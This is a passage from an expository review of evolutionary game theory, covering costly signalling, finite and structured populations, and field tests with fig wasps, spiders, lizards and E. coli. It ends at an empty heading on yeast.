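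Huttegger and Zollman (2010) explain in *The Limits of ESS Methodology* why the pooling states that attract these populations are not ESSs. The reason has little to do with how long the states last. When no child signals, a parent that never gives food behaves like one that would give it in response to a signal. Selection favours neither, so their proportions can drift. Pooling is therefore a range of neighbouring states, and in none of them does selection eliminate every newcomer, as an ESS requires. Yet a population that starts near such a state generally stays near it, a weaker property called Lyapunov stability. Huttegger and Zollman expect the same in many games whose players move in turn, because a player's plan for a situation that never arises has no effect on its payoff.

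When signalling lowers a child's payoff too little to guarantee honesty, a hybrid equilibrium can arise. Suppose that signalling in the example lowers the payoff by 0.1 and that only four children in ten are needy, so a parent without information would keep its food. At the hybrid equilibrium, all the needy children and two-thirds of the healthy ones signal, so half of all signals are false. Parents respond to 40% of signals, which means that a healthy child does equally well by lying or keeping quiet. This state is not an ESS either, because each side mixes two strategies that do equally well. Nearby populations nevertheless move towards such mixtures of honest and dishonest children, cycling as they do so.

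In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) tested how general these findings are. They randomly generated 1,000 versions of the game, with every parameter between 0 and 1, in which honest signalling was an equilibrium and healthy children had a reason to lie. They ran each version from 1,000 random starting points for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, the basin of attraction of honest signalling was extremely small, and it tended to be smaller the more the signal reduced fitness. In another 1,000 games, signalling reduced fitness too little to keep everyone honest, and populations reached the hybrid equilibrium, in which signals are only partly honest, considerably more often than they had reached full honesty in the first set. Kane and Zollman then let children choose between two signals, one of which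 reduced fitness more than the other, so that both outcomes were possible in the same game. In the vast majority of these games, populations were more likely to reach the hybrid equilibrium.

Huttegger and Zollman conclude that biologists who relied on the signalling ESS had solved one problem but created another. Maynard Smith's model explains why honest signalling, once established, would persist. But if the cost that makes honest signalling stable also makes it hard to reach, that cost may not be why real signals are honest. Bergstrom, who worked with them on a related model, told Quanta Magazine (2013) that finding an ESS "isn't enough to tell you whether evolution can actually end up there".

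The argument is more convincing than the percentages. A basin that covers 20% of starting points gives a 20% chance of honest signalling only if every starting point is equally likely, and nobody has a reason to think they are. A random start usually includes plenty of parents who already respond to the signal. If signalling is new to a species, the population presumably begins close to pooling, and honest signalling is less likely to evolve than the figure suggests. It is more likely to evolve if parents already respond to something similar, such as the restlessness of a hungry chick. A biologist who wants to use these simulations to explain a particular signal would need to know how the species behaved before it had the signal.

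### Do costs keep animals honest?

Timothy Polnaszek and David Stephens tested how signal costs affect honesty in pairs of blue jays. The sender saw a light that indicated which of two conditions held, and could signal by hopping to a perch. The receiver, in the next cage, then chose a perch of its own, and both birds earned food according to that choice. To make signalling costly, the experimenters required the sender to fly back and forth before it could use a perch. Polnaszek and Stephens report in *Why not lie?* that senders whose interests matched the receiver's were honest however much flying was required. When interests conflicted, senders often deceived the receiver if signalling took little flying, and did so far less if it took a lot.

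Számadó and Penn praised the experiment in *Why does costly signalling evolve?* but denied that it supports the handicap principle. Zahavi held that receivers judge a signal by its visible cost, but the receiving jays could not see the flights. Grafen's model requires the same signal to cost a poor signaller more than a good one, whereas in the experiment the cost was the same in both conditions. The experimenters also imposed the flights, so the result cannot show that selection would produce such costs. These objections count against the experiment as a test of Zahavi's or Grafen's theory, but it is a better test of Maynard Smith's game, in which every signaller also bears the same cost and only the benefits differ. Polnaszek and Stephens replied in *Why are signals reliable?* (2015) that costs can be necessary for honesty, though not in all circumstances.

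A deeper objection is that honesty depends on the penalty a liar would face, and an honest signaller may face none. In the Sir Philip Sidney example, a penalty of 0.3 on healthy children alone would deter them as well as one on all children. Needy children could then signal without penalty, and would gain if signalling improved their chance of food at all. The 46-point obstacle therefore exists only if honest children are also penalized.

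Two experiments fit this picture. In *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, researchers altered the dark facial stripe that a cooperative fish uses as a signal. Fish with artificially darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with paled stripes received 1.5 times as much, so other fish punished the mismatch in both directions. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports a laboratory experiment with people in which high-quality signallers paid for the stronger signal, sent it free of charge, or received money for sending it. The researchers separately varied whether the stronger signal was relatively more expensive for low-quality signallers. This difference in relative expense had a much larger effect on the reliability of communication than the price for high-quality signallers did.

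Számadó and colleagues want biologists to give up the handicap principle. They argue that Grafen misread his own model, in which males are honest because exaggerating would reduce their survival more than it increased their matings, and nothing is wasted. They also cite studies that failed to find the predicted handicaps in peacocks' trains, the structures that male bowerbirds build, and the begging calls of chicks. Their evidence is strong against Zahavi's claim that all reliable signals must be wasteful. It does not rule out the narrower claim that a loss of fitness can deter lying when interests conflict. The blue jays illustrate this narrower claim, and Számadó and Penn did not dispute it.

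### In defence of the static test

An ESS analysis requires fewer assumptions than a simulation. A biologist can check whether a newcomer would do better than the residents without specifying the mutation rate or the population's size and spatial arrangement, which are unknown for most species. Huttegger and Zollman think this explains the method's appeal. The method also has a mathematical basis, since an ESS is stable under the replicator equation and under a wider class of dynamics in which strategies with higher payoffs always grow faster.

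The simulations, by contrast, rely on many idealizations. Kane and Zollman treated parents and children as two separate populations that evolve independently, although every parent was once a child. They left out mutation and chance events. They also added the cost of the signal to the cost of going hungry, which Számadó and colleagues consider completely unrealistic for most biological cases, because survival and reproduction combine by multiplication. Huttegger and Zollman acknowledge that their conclusions rest on the replicator dynamics and could change in finite or structured populations. *Maynard Smith revisited*, a 2025 study of the same game, shows that a different process can favour a different state. Its computer agents learned by trial and error, and for a range of parameters most of them came to hand over the resource without any signal.

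Despite this defence, the fact that a state is an ESS does not show that it evolved. If the appeal of an ESS is that it holds whatever the process, populations should reach it under many processes. But in the signalling games they often fail to reach it even under the equation that most closely matches the ESS concept. The dynamics may be false in detail, but leaving them out means tacitly assuming that the population started in the ESS's basin of attraction.

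How much this matters depends on the game. When an ESS contains all the available strategies, as the mixture of Hawks and Doves does, the replicator dynamics leads to it from any population that contains them all, so the static test is enough. For traits that vary continuously, such as body size, Eshel and others showed in the 1980s that mutants may be unable to invade a population with a certain size, even though selection drives populations of nearly that size away from it. Theorists therefore also test these traits for convergence stability, which means that mutants closer to the ESS can invade populations near it. For games with several stable outcomes or sequential moves, Huttegger and Zollman recommend finding the ESSs and then mapping the basins of attraction under more than one dynamic.

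## Infinite populations and random encounters

The basic Hawk-Dove game assumes an infinite population and random encounters. Both idealizations are also standard in work with the replicator equation, and theorists have studied what happens to the predictions when they drop either assumption.

### Luck in a finite population

Most of this work uses the Moran process, a model from population genetics. The population has a fixed size N. At each step, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring inherits its strategy and replaces a randomly chosen individual. Without mutation, a strategy that dies out never returns, so eventually everyone uses the same one. Theorists call this outcome fixation, and judge a new strategy by the probability that the descendants of a single newcomer take over the population.

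If all strategies do equally well, a single newcomer has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N individuals. This is because the descendants of one individual will eventually make up the entire population, and each individual is equally likely to be that one. Selection favours a newcomer if its chance is higher than 1/N. Even a favoured newcomer will usually fail. In a population of 1,000, for example, a newcomer with twice the neutral chance has only a 0.2% chance of taking over.

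Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, give a game in which the size of the population determines which strategy selection favours:

| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | 2 | 5 |
| B earns | 4 | 8 |

B earns more than A against either opponent, so under the replicator equation B takes over any mixed population. In a population of one A and one B, however, the two can meet only each other, so A earns 5 and B earns 4. If fitness equals payoff, A takes over with a probability of about 56%, above the neutral 50%. With a second B in the population, A still earns 5, but each B averages 6, and A's chance of taking over is 28%, below the neutral 33%.

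The effect arises because no individual plays against itself. In the population of two, B never meets another B and so never earns the 8 that makes it the better strategy. In the Hawk-Dove game, the same correction adds exactly one Hawk. With V = 6 and C = 10, Hawks and Doves earn the same when the number of Hawks is 0.6N + 1, compared with 0.6N in the infinite model. That is seven Hawks in a population of ten and 601 in a population of 1,000, where the infinite model is accurate enough for any practical purpose.

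### The one-third law

Finite size can also matter in large populations. Suppose two individuals earn 3 each if both follow a new convention, 1 each if both follow the old one, and nothing if they follow different ones. In an infinite population, the old convention is an ESS because rare newcomers earn almost nothing. The new convention spreads only once more than a quarter of the population follows it. In a finite population, its share can rise above a quarter by chance.

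How likely this is depends on the strength of selection, meaning how much the game affects reproduction. Under the one-third law, a single newcomer in a large population with weak selection, where the game has only a slight effect, has a better than neutral chance of taking over if its strategy would earn more than its rival when a third of the population uses it. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) credits the law to a 2004 publication by Martin Nowak and colleagues. At a share of one third, followers of the new convention earn 1 on average and followers of the old one earn 2/3, so selection favours a single newcomer even though the old convention is an ESS. A new convention meets this condition only if its payoff is more than twice that of the old one.

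In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2009) explain the fraction by noting that, averaged over an invasion, an invader meets its own kind in a third of its encounters. Their formulas also show how small the effect is. In a population of 100, if one unit of payoff changes fitness by 0.1%, the invader's chance of taking over is about 1.02% instead of 1%. If one unit changes fitness by 10%, the chance drops to about 0.7%, because selection usually removes the invaders while they are few. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) reports that under strong selection, the stability test for finite populations becomes the same as the one for infinite populations.

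*Universality of weak selection* (2010) reports that, within its range, the law holds for a very large class of the processes used in population genetics, but also discusses exceptions. The law assumes a fixed population size, and in the simulations of *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016), it could fail when the population was growing.

### Mixtures and cycles in finite populations

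No mixture of strategies lasts forever in the Moran process. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) compares the final outcome of this process in large populations with that of the replicator equation. For two-player games with two strategies, the two outcomes agree if one strategy is always better or if players do better by doing the same as others. If the replicator equation leads to a stable mixture, they agree only when the mixture is exactly half and half. For example, a large population with an ESS of 60% Hawks will end up all Hawks from almost any starting mixture.

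This is less damaging to the infinite model than it sounds. Traulsen and Hauert point out that the average time to fixation in such games grows exponentially with population size, so fixation practically never happens in a large population. Over any period a biologist could observe, the share of Hawks would fluctuate around 60%.

The endless cycles of rock-paper-scissors are more fragile, because in a finite population chance widens the swings on average until a strategy dies out. Even when wins count for more than losses, a finite population tends towards the equal mixture only if it is large enough. Traulsen and Hauert put the critical size at 2 + 42/(w(1 − s)), where a win adds 1 to an individual's payoff, a loss subtracts s, and w is the weight of the game in the individual's fitness. With s = 0.8 and w = 0.1, populations of fewer than about 2,100 tend to lose strategies.

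### Meeting one's own kind

The assumption of random encounters matters most in models of cooperation. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a cooperator gives up c units of payoff to provide its partner with a larger benefit b. A defector gives up nothing and provides nothing.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | b − c | −c |
| A defector earns | b | 0 |

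Two cooperators do better than two defectors, but an individual earns c more by defecting, whatever its partner does. If x is the share of cooperators and encounters are random, the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −cx(1 − x), and cooperators disappear. A finite population of N individuals does not help them, since a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is below 1/N.

Now let individuals meet their own kind more often than chance would predict. If pᵢ is the share of strategy i, the probability that an individual using it meets another of the same kind is

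p(i meets i) = pᵢ + ε(1 − pᵢ).

The correlation coefficient ε is 0 when encounters are random and 1 when individuals meet only their own kind. Let p be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability p + ε(1 − p). A defector meets another defector with probability (1 − p) + εp, which leaves a probability of p(1 − ε) that it meets a cooperator. The average payoffs are therefore

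- b[p + ε(1 − p)] − c for a cooperator, and
- bp(1 − ε) for a defector.

Subtracting the second from the first gives εb − c, so cooperation spreads if ε is greater than c/b. Because p cancels, the condition is the same whether cooperators are rare or common. With b = 5 and c = 1, for example, ε must exceed 0.2. If ε is 0.3 and one individual in ten cooperates, cooperators meet each other 37% of the time and earn 0.85, while defectors meet cooperators 7% of the time and earn 0.35.

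The condition has the same form as biologist William Hamilton's 1964 rule for altruism between relatives, with genetic relatedness in place of ε. Correlation can also arise without kinship, for instance if individuals choose their partners, and it is important in models of bargaining.

Applying the same formula to the Hawk-Dove game changes its equilibrium. With V = 6 and C = 10, the equilibrium share of Hawks is (3 − 8ε)/(5(1 − ε)). A correlation of only 0.1 lowers this share from 60% to 49%, and at 0.375 Hawks disappear because they meet each other too often. A biologist who used the random-encounter model for a species that lives in small family groups could therefore be badly wrong, even if the population were huge.

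### Cooperation on a lattice

The formula treats ε as a fixed number and does not explain where it comes from. In 1992 Nowak and Robert May built a model in which correlation arises by itself. They placed cooperators and defectors on a square lattice, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours and then copied the most successful strategy nearby.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows three runs of such a model. In all three, defecting was the better reply to either move. In the first two, mutual cooperation earned each player 1.1, mutual defection earned each 0.1, and a cooperator facing a defector earned nothing. When a defector earned 2.8 from a cooperator, everyone was defecting by the sixth generation, as the replicator equation predicts. When a defector earned 1.2, cooperators survived and occupied most of the lattice, with small patches of defectors that grew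 and shrank in a regular cycle. In the third run, a defector earned an intermediate 1.61 from a cooperator, and regions of cooperators and defectors kept invading each other without the population ever settling.

To see why one number makes such a difference, suppose each site has eight neighbours and a straight border separates cooperators from defectors. A defector at the border has three cooperating neighbours. With the payoff of 2.8, it earns 8.9 in total, slightly more than the 8.8 earned by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, so defection spreads. With the payoff of 1.2, it earns only 4.1, less than the 5.5 earned by a cooperator at the border, which has five cooperating neighbours, so cooperation spreads.

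### Why the order of birth and death matters

In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found that in networks where everyone has k neighbours, selection favours cooperation if the benefit of a cooperative act, b, is more than k times its cost, c. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, list the conditions behind the derivation. Selection is weak, and the network is infinite and contains no triangles, so an individual's neighbours are not neighbours of each other. The population changes by death-birth updating, in which a randomly chosen individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site.

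On such a network, offspring live next to their parents, so neighbours tend to be of the same type. If x is the overall share of cooperators, a cooperator's neighbour is a cooperator with probability x + (1 − x)/(k − 1). This is the correlation formula again, with ε = 1/(k − 1). The correct threshold for b/c is k, rather than the k − 1 that the condition ε > c/b would give, because success depends on who competes with whom as well as on who meets whom.

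When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty site, the individual that died was a neighbour of both and treated both alike, so only their other k − 1 neighbours can make a difference. Each of the cooperator's other neighbours is more likely to be a cooperator than each of the defector's, by 1/(k − 1), so on average the cooperator has exactly one more cooperating neighbour. That neighbour gives it an extra benefit b, but it loses c for each of its k neighbours. The cooperator therefore has the higher average payoff if b > kc.

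Birth-death updating reverses the two steps. An individual anywhere in the population reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Individuals still live beside their own type to the same degree, but a cooperator and a defector that could replace each other are now neighbours. The cooperator again has one extra cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector receives b from the cooperator beside it. The benefits cancel, and the cooperator is kc worse off however large b is. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019), by Allen, Lippner and Nowak, extends this negative result to all networks in which every site is equally likely to change hands without selection. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) finds that, when groups also compete, cooperation under birth-death updating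 on such networks needs stronger competition between groups than it does when individuals meet at random.

Other changes to the updating rule also matter. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) proves that, for large finite networks, the threshold rises from k to k + 2 if individuals imitate their neighbours but may also keep their own strategy. In *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, Wang and Szolnoki (2023) found that giving weight to the payoff of the individual whose site is at stake always made cooperation harder, and that beyond a certain weight no benefit was large enough. To apply any of these rules to a species, a biologist would have to know how vacancies arise and who competes for them, which the replicator equation leaves out.

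### When neighbours hinder cooperation

Living among neighbours can also harm cooperators, as Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed in 2004 using the snowdrift game. In this game, snow blocks the road for two drivers, and each can shovel or wait. Suppose getting home is worth 4 to each driver and clearing the road costs 2. If both shovel, they split the cost and earn 3 each. If only one shovels, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 4. If neither does, both earn nothing.

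A player here does better by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. The payoffs are ranked as in the Hawk-Dove game, with cooperators as the Doves. When encounters are random, the population settles at two-thirds cooperators. The correlation formula predicts that any positive ε will raise this share, to 78% if ε is 0.1.

In the snowdrift game, Hauert and Doebeli often found fewer cooperators on lattices than with random encounters, and sometimes none. Cooperators in the lattice Prisoner's Dilemma survive in compact clusters, where most of their neighbours also cooperate. In the snowdrift game, players do better by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so clusters of cooperators grow into thin branches with defectors along both sides. A fixed ε cannot represent this, because the correlation on a lattice depends on the game and changes as the population evolves.

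### Which results survive

The examples suggest that the margin by which a prediction holds in the simple model is a poor guide to whether it will withstand a change of assumptions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays c more against every opponent and at every share of cooperators, so the simple model predicts that cooperators will disappear. Yet moderately correlated encounters overturn this prediction. The balance of Hawks and Doves depends on an exact equality of payoffs, but it survives the move to finite populations almost unchanged, at least for as long as anyone could watch. The payoff tables don't show which predictions will survive, because they contain no information about the size of the population, who lives next to whom, or whether births come before deaths. To find out, a modeller has to change the assumption and calculate again.

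The same caution applies to the more detailed models. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury 2026) shows that, despite the earlier negative result, birth-death updating can favour cooperation if some neighbours have more contact than others. On any network of at least six sites with a path that visits them all, some pattern of contacts favours cooperation under weak selection whenever b exceeds c. The pattern protects two sites that neighbours' offspring rarely take over. Each protected site spreads its strategy to the sites around it, and the resulting groups, one of cooperators and one of defectors, then compete as wholes. As b approaches c, however, the contacts must become extremely unequal. Birth-death updating therefore allows cooperation in principle, but real networks may seldom have the contacts it needs.

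The stability of a convention also depends on how many neighbours each individual has. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, studied birth-death updating with two kinds of mutant present at once. With few neighbours, only the convention whose followers earned most from each other remained stable. The strategy "Hawk if owner, Dove if intruder", an ESS in an infinite population with random encounters, also lost its stability when individuals had few neighbours. These calculations assume weak selection and start with ten mutants in populations of 11 to 200, so mutants are not rare in the smallest populations. The results are better evidence that a group of mutants can overturn a convention than that a single mutant can.

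Other studies adjust the b/c > k rule without overturning it. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) reports that, under death-birth updating, the threshold falls if players can move between games with different benefits. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) extends the rule to interactions among more than two individuals. When some individuals have many more connections than others, the extended rule's predicted threshold differs from the one in simulations, though b/c must still exceed it for cooperation to evolve.

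Mathematicians can now calculate exact conditions for cooperation on any given network if selection is weak. Wang and colleagues note that the largest such calculation reported covers a population of about 5,000, whereas a laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000. When selection is strong, exact solutions exist only for special networks such as stars, and modellers generally have to use simulations.

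## How the models fare against animals and microbes

Changing a model's assumptions shows which of its predictions are fragile, but testing whether they are true requires measurements. In the most convincing tests, biologists measure the payoffs separately from the behaviour, then use the model to predict how common the behaviour is or how much of it they will see. Many tests are less convincing. Some models predict the direction of an effect correctly but get its size wrong. In other cases the modeller chooses payoffs that reproduce the behaviour, so the fit is no evidence that the payoffs are correct.

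### Sons and daughters

Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio starts from the fact that every child has one mother and one father. Suppose a generation consists of 20 males and 80 females, and each female raises four young. The 320 young have only 20 fathers, so a male averages 16 young, four times as many as a female. A mother of four sons then has 64 grandchildren, and a mother of four daughters has 16. Any inherited tendency to produce sons will spread until males are no longer scarce.

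Riechert and Hammerstein (1983), in *Game Theory in the Ecological Context*, write this argument as a game. The payoff is a mother's number of grandchildren, because the advantage of having sons or daughters does not show up any earlier. If every female has N offspring, a mother who produces a fraction I of sons, in a population where the fraction is J, has

W(I, J) = N²[1 − I + I(1 − J)/J]

grandchildren. The term 1 − I counts those born to her daughters. The rest are the children of her sons, each of whom mates with (1 − J)/J females on average. When J is one half, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of I, so a mother can have all sons or all daughters at no loss. The argument therefore fixes the ratio in the population but not in any one family. An even ratio is still an ESS, because newcomers who tip the population towards one sex have fewer grandchildren than the residents.

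Strictly, Fisher predicted equal total investment in sons and daughters, not equal numbers. If a son takes twice as much food to raise as a daughter, the stable ratio is one son to two daughters. Each son then has, on average, twice as many young as each daughter, which offsets the extra food needed to raise him.

An even sex ratio is weak evidence for the theory. In mammals, half of a male's sperm carry an X chromosome and half carry a Y, so sons and daughters would be roughly equal in number even if selection had never acted on the ratio. A harder test comes from species in which mothers control the sex of their young and the theory predicts an uneven ratio.

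### Fig wasps

A female fig wasp crawls into a fig, pollinates its flowers and lays her eggs there. In most species her sons never leave the fig and mate inside it, often with their own sisters. The mated females then fly off to find new figs. If a mother has the fig to herself, extra sons only compete with their brothers. William Hamilton called this local mate competition, and in 1967 he calculated the sex ratio it should produce.

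Suppose two mothers share a fig and each lays 20 eggs, half of them male. Each mother has ten daughters, and her sons mate with ten of the fig's 20 females, so her daughters and her sons' mates add up to 20. If one mother switches to five sons and 15 daughters, her sons get a third of the matings with the fig's 25 females, and her total rises to 23.3.

More generally, let n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs. One produces a fraction s of sons and the others a fraction r. Her payoff is proportional to

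w = (1 − s) + [s/(s + (n − 1)r)] × [(1 − s) + (n − 1)(1 − r)].

Her daughters contribute 1 − s, and the product is her sons' share of all the matings in the fig. At the ESS, s equals r and the derivative of w with respect to s is zero, which gives

r = (n − 1)/2n.

The formula predicts 25% sons with two mothers, 33% with three and 37.5% with four. As the number of mothers grows, the share of sons approaches Fisher's one half. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which Hamilton interpreted as just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

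Hamilton later added a correction for inbreeding. Male wasps, like male bees and ants, have no father, so mating between siblings makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons. The correction multiplies the predicted ratio by (1 + F)/(1 + 2F), where F measures inbreeding from 0 to 1. In 1985 the biologist Edward Allen Herre adapted the formula to species in which the number of mothers varies from fig to fig. His version predicts 21% sons when two mothers share a fig in a species that averages two per fig, and 18% in a more inbred species that averages 1.16. (The average in question is the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to figs with few mothers.)

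Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, compared these predictions with 36 data sets from 25 species. The data strongly matched the predictions in direction but not in amount. Broods were mostly female, as predicted. The share of sons fell between one mother and two in only two of 33 data sets, and some evidence supported the prediction about inbred species. But the wasps generally produced too few sons. The average shortfall was 1.5 percentage points with two mothers and 4.3 points with three, and 17 of the 20 species with data on three mothers produced too few.

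The payoffs help explain why the wasps adjust their sex ratios in the right direction more reliably than by the right amount. A lone mother who produces 10% sons instead of 50% raises her fitness by 80%, but fine adjustments add far less. If the best response to a companion is 45 sons among 210 eggs, anything from 42 to 48 sons comes within 0.1% of the maximum fitness. The best number also changes with the size and sex ratio of the companion's brood, so selection does not consistently favor any one number.

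The wasps may have a higher share of sons in a crowd without counting their companions. If a mother lays most of her sons first, her share of sons will be higher when crowding stops her before she has finished. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, killed mothers of five species with ether after an hour of laying. Between 66% and 70% of their offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% when mothers laid for their whole lives. Laying order cannot be the whole explanation in every species, because in two species mothers had more sons when researchers gave them a companion that could not produce offspring than when they were alone.

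Some modellers have therefore changed the strategy they expect selection to act on. In the revised models, a mother lays a fixed number of sons before any daughters, and selection sets that number according to how many other mothers she can expect to share a fig with. The models keep Hamilton's payoffs but do not assume that a mother adjusts her behaviour to each fig. They described the broods of lone mothers well in six species.

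### Dung flies and digger wasps

Parker closely predicted how long dung flies copulate from separately measured rates of searching and fertilization. His work on where the males search was also a quantitative success. Females prefer fresh dung, but the more males wait at the freshest pat, the fewer females each gets. If males can move freely and cannot keep rivals away, they should spread out until a male's mating prospects are the same at every pat. Parker found that the males' distribution matched this prediction, and Riechert and Hammerstein report a similar result for mallards at feeding patches.

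A third test on the same flies failed. Males wrestle for possession of females, and Parker compared these struggles with the war of attrition, a game in which two identical animals compete and the more persistent one wins. No fixed limit on persistence is stable in this game, because a newcomer who held out slightly longer would always win. At the ESS the limits vary randomly, so that a contest is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has lasted. The struggles seemed to follow this pattern when Parker pooled them, but not when he divided them into categories. The pooled data had matched the model even though its central assumption, that the opponents are identical, was plainly false. Parker suggested that the males assess each other's strength as they struggle.

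Researchers have used digger wasps to test the prediction that two strategies can coexist only if they do equally well on average. Female *Sphex ichneumoneus* usually dig and stock a burrow alone, but sometimes two occupy the same burrow. They fight whenever they meet, and only one lays an egg there. In *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp*, Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins (1979) first tried a model in which some wasps start burrows, others join them, and the wasps that started the burrows benefit from being joined. Field data from two North American populations decisively contradicted this model.

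Their second model redefined the strategies. Wasps often abandon burrows that become temporarily unsuitable, and a wasp that moves into one avoids having to dig her own. She cannot tell whether the burrow is still in use, so sharing is an unfortunate side effect of looking for empty burrows. The model's quantitative predictions fitted one population very well but failed in the other.

Riechert and Hammerstein inferred that the second population was apparently not at an ESS. They may be right, but the model could also fit poorly because the population was playing a different game from the one modeled.

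### Contests between spiders

The strategy "Hawk if owner, Dove if intruder" was once a popular explanation of why territory owners usually win, but it has not held up well. The opposite convention, under which owners always give way, is an ESS under the same conditions in the simple model, yet animals seldom follow it. Owners may instead win because they are bigger and better fighters, which would also explain how they got their territories.

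Peter Hammerstein and the ecologist Susan Riechert included both size and ownership in their model of *Agelenopsis aperta*, a desert spider that fights over web sites. They analysed two populations separately. In a New Mexico grassland, where food and good sites are scarce, the model predicts that owners will fight. In an Arizona woodland beside a permanent stream, where both are plentiful, it predicts that the smaller spider will withdraw and the larger one will only display.

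The grassland spiders behaved much as predicted. When owner and intruder were equal in weight, 77% of owners escalated to potentially injurious behaviour. The streamside woodland spiders were less aggressive, but 43% of owners still escalated. The model correctly predicted which population would fight more, but was wrong about how much the woodland spiders would fight.

Riechert (1993), in *Investigation of potential gene flow limitation of behavioral adaptation*, examined why the streamside spiders did not behave as predicted. The stream had existed for hundreds of years, so the habitat was not new. Another population in similar conditions, but without neighbours in drier places, did behave as predicted. Riechert suspected that immigrants from the surrounding dry country kept bringing in genes for aggression. She put up low fences with traps along them to record the spiders' movements. Eight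 of 19 spiders from the neighbouring evergreen woodland were crossing into the streamside habitat, while only one of 30 streamside spiders was going the other way. Comparisons of enzyme variants also indicated that the populations had interbred.

She then stocked eight enclosures beside the stream with young spiders from the same ten egg cases and kept immigrants out. Netting protected four enclosures from birds. After six months the open enclosures held an average of 11 spiders and the netted ones 19. Survivors in the open enclosures hid for longer when a puff of air imitated a bird, and they lost most of their contests against spiders of equal weight from the netted enclosures. Their offspring, raised in the laboratory, showed the same differences.

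Riechert concluded that immigration prevents the population from adapting. The experiment clearly shows that birds remove bold spiders, but it supports her conclusion less directly, because no enclosure admitted immigrants. Three of the four open enclosures also produced no young, so the offspring result comes from a single plot. The isolated population that behaves as predicted is probably better evidence for the effect of immigration.

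Immigration also does not fully explain the spiders' behaviour. With so much food, streamside spiders should attack profitable prey and ignore the rest, but they attacked profitable prey 51% of the time and unprofitable prey 55% of the time. Spiders from dry habitats attacked profitable prey at least 77% of the time, so mixing them with choosy local spiders should not produce a rate as low as 51%.

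*Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games*, in *American Scientist*, describes grassland and streamside spiders as different ecotypes (populations of one species in different environments), each with its own game. Riechert's work suggests that the model's error lay less in the payoffs than in treating the streamside population as closed.

### Rock-paper-scissors in lizards and bacteria

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take large territories from blue males but cannot watch all the females in them. Yellow males look like females and mate there unnoticed. Blue males guard their females closely and keep yellow males away. Each colour therefore has an advantage over one rival and a disadvantage against the other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

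Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed one population from 1990 to 1995 and estimated the payoffs from field data. *Multi-strategy evolutionary games* reports that their model predicted the oscillations in the three colours. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* confirmed the cycle of advantages by repeating the analysis with a broader measure of fitness, a record that ran to 2013, and three additional experimental populations.

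These studies base their payoffs on the lizards' reproduction, which is better than choosing payoffs to suit the result. But the estimates come from the same lizards whose numbers they are meant to explain, so an error in the field data could affect both the payoffs and the numbers. The explanation also has not carried over to every lizard with several colours. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* found no similar differences among the colour types of the European wall lizard. The review *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* treats a stable mixture of competing tactics as only one of the possible explanations for a species having several forms.

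Researchers can control experiments on bacteria much more strictly. Some strains of *Escherichia coli* release a toxin that kills sensitive strains but not resistant ones. Resistance slows growth, and making the toxin slows it more. Producers therefore kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow producers. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew the three types together. All three persisted when cells interacted only with their neighbours, but one type took over when the population was well mixed.

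The review *Spatial structure* explains why mixing changes the outcome. In a mixed culture, a few producers bear the burden of making a toxin, but every bacterium that survives it benefits. On a solid surface, the toxin stays close to the producers, and their own offspring fill the space it clears. Kerr's experiment confirmed that local interaction can preserve a cycle that mixing destroys. It tested which outcome would occur, not the exact frequencies.

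Later experiments checked the payoffs separately. In *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, researchers grew each strain alone in three media before letting the strains compete. Sensitive cells always grew fastest and producers slowest, as the game requires. But the gap between their growth rates changed with the nutrients, so the payoff values hold only for the medium in which they were measured.

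Such changes can determine whether the strains coexist. *Nutrient-responsive regulation determines biodiversity in a colicin-mediated bacterial community* reports that the rate at which producers release the toxin determines whether all three types survive at small scales or the sensitive type dies out. Both outcomes have occurred in experiments in mice, and differences in nutrients may be the reason.

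The cycle can also favor the weakest competitor. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes three engineered strains, each with a toxin that kills one of the others. The strain with the weakest toxin came to dominate. A strain that kills its victims slowly leaves more of them alive to kill the strain that threatens it.

### Sharing sugar in yeast

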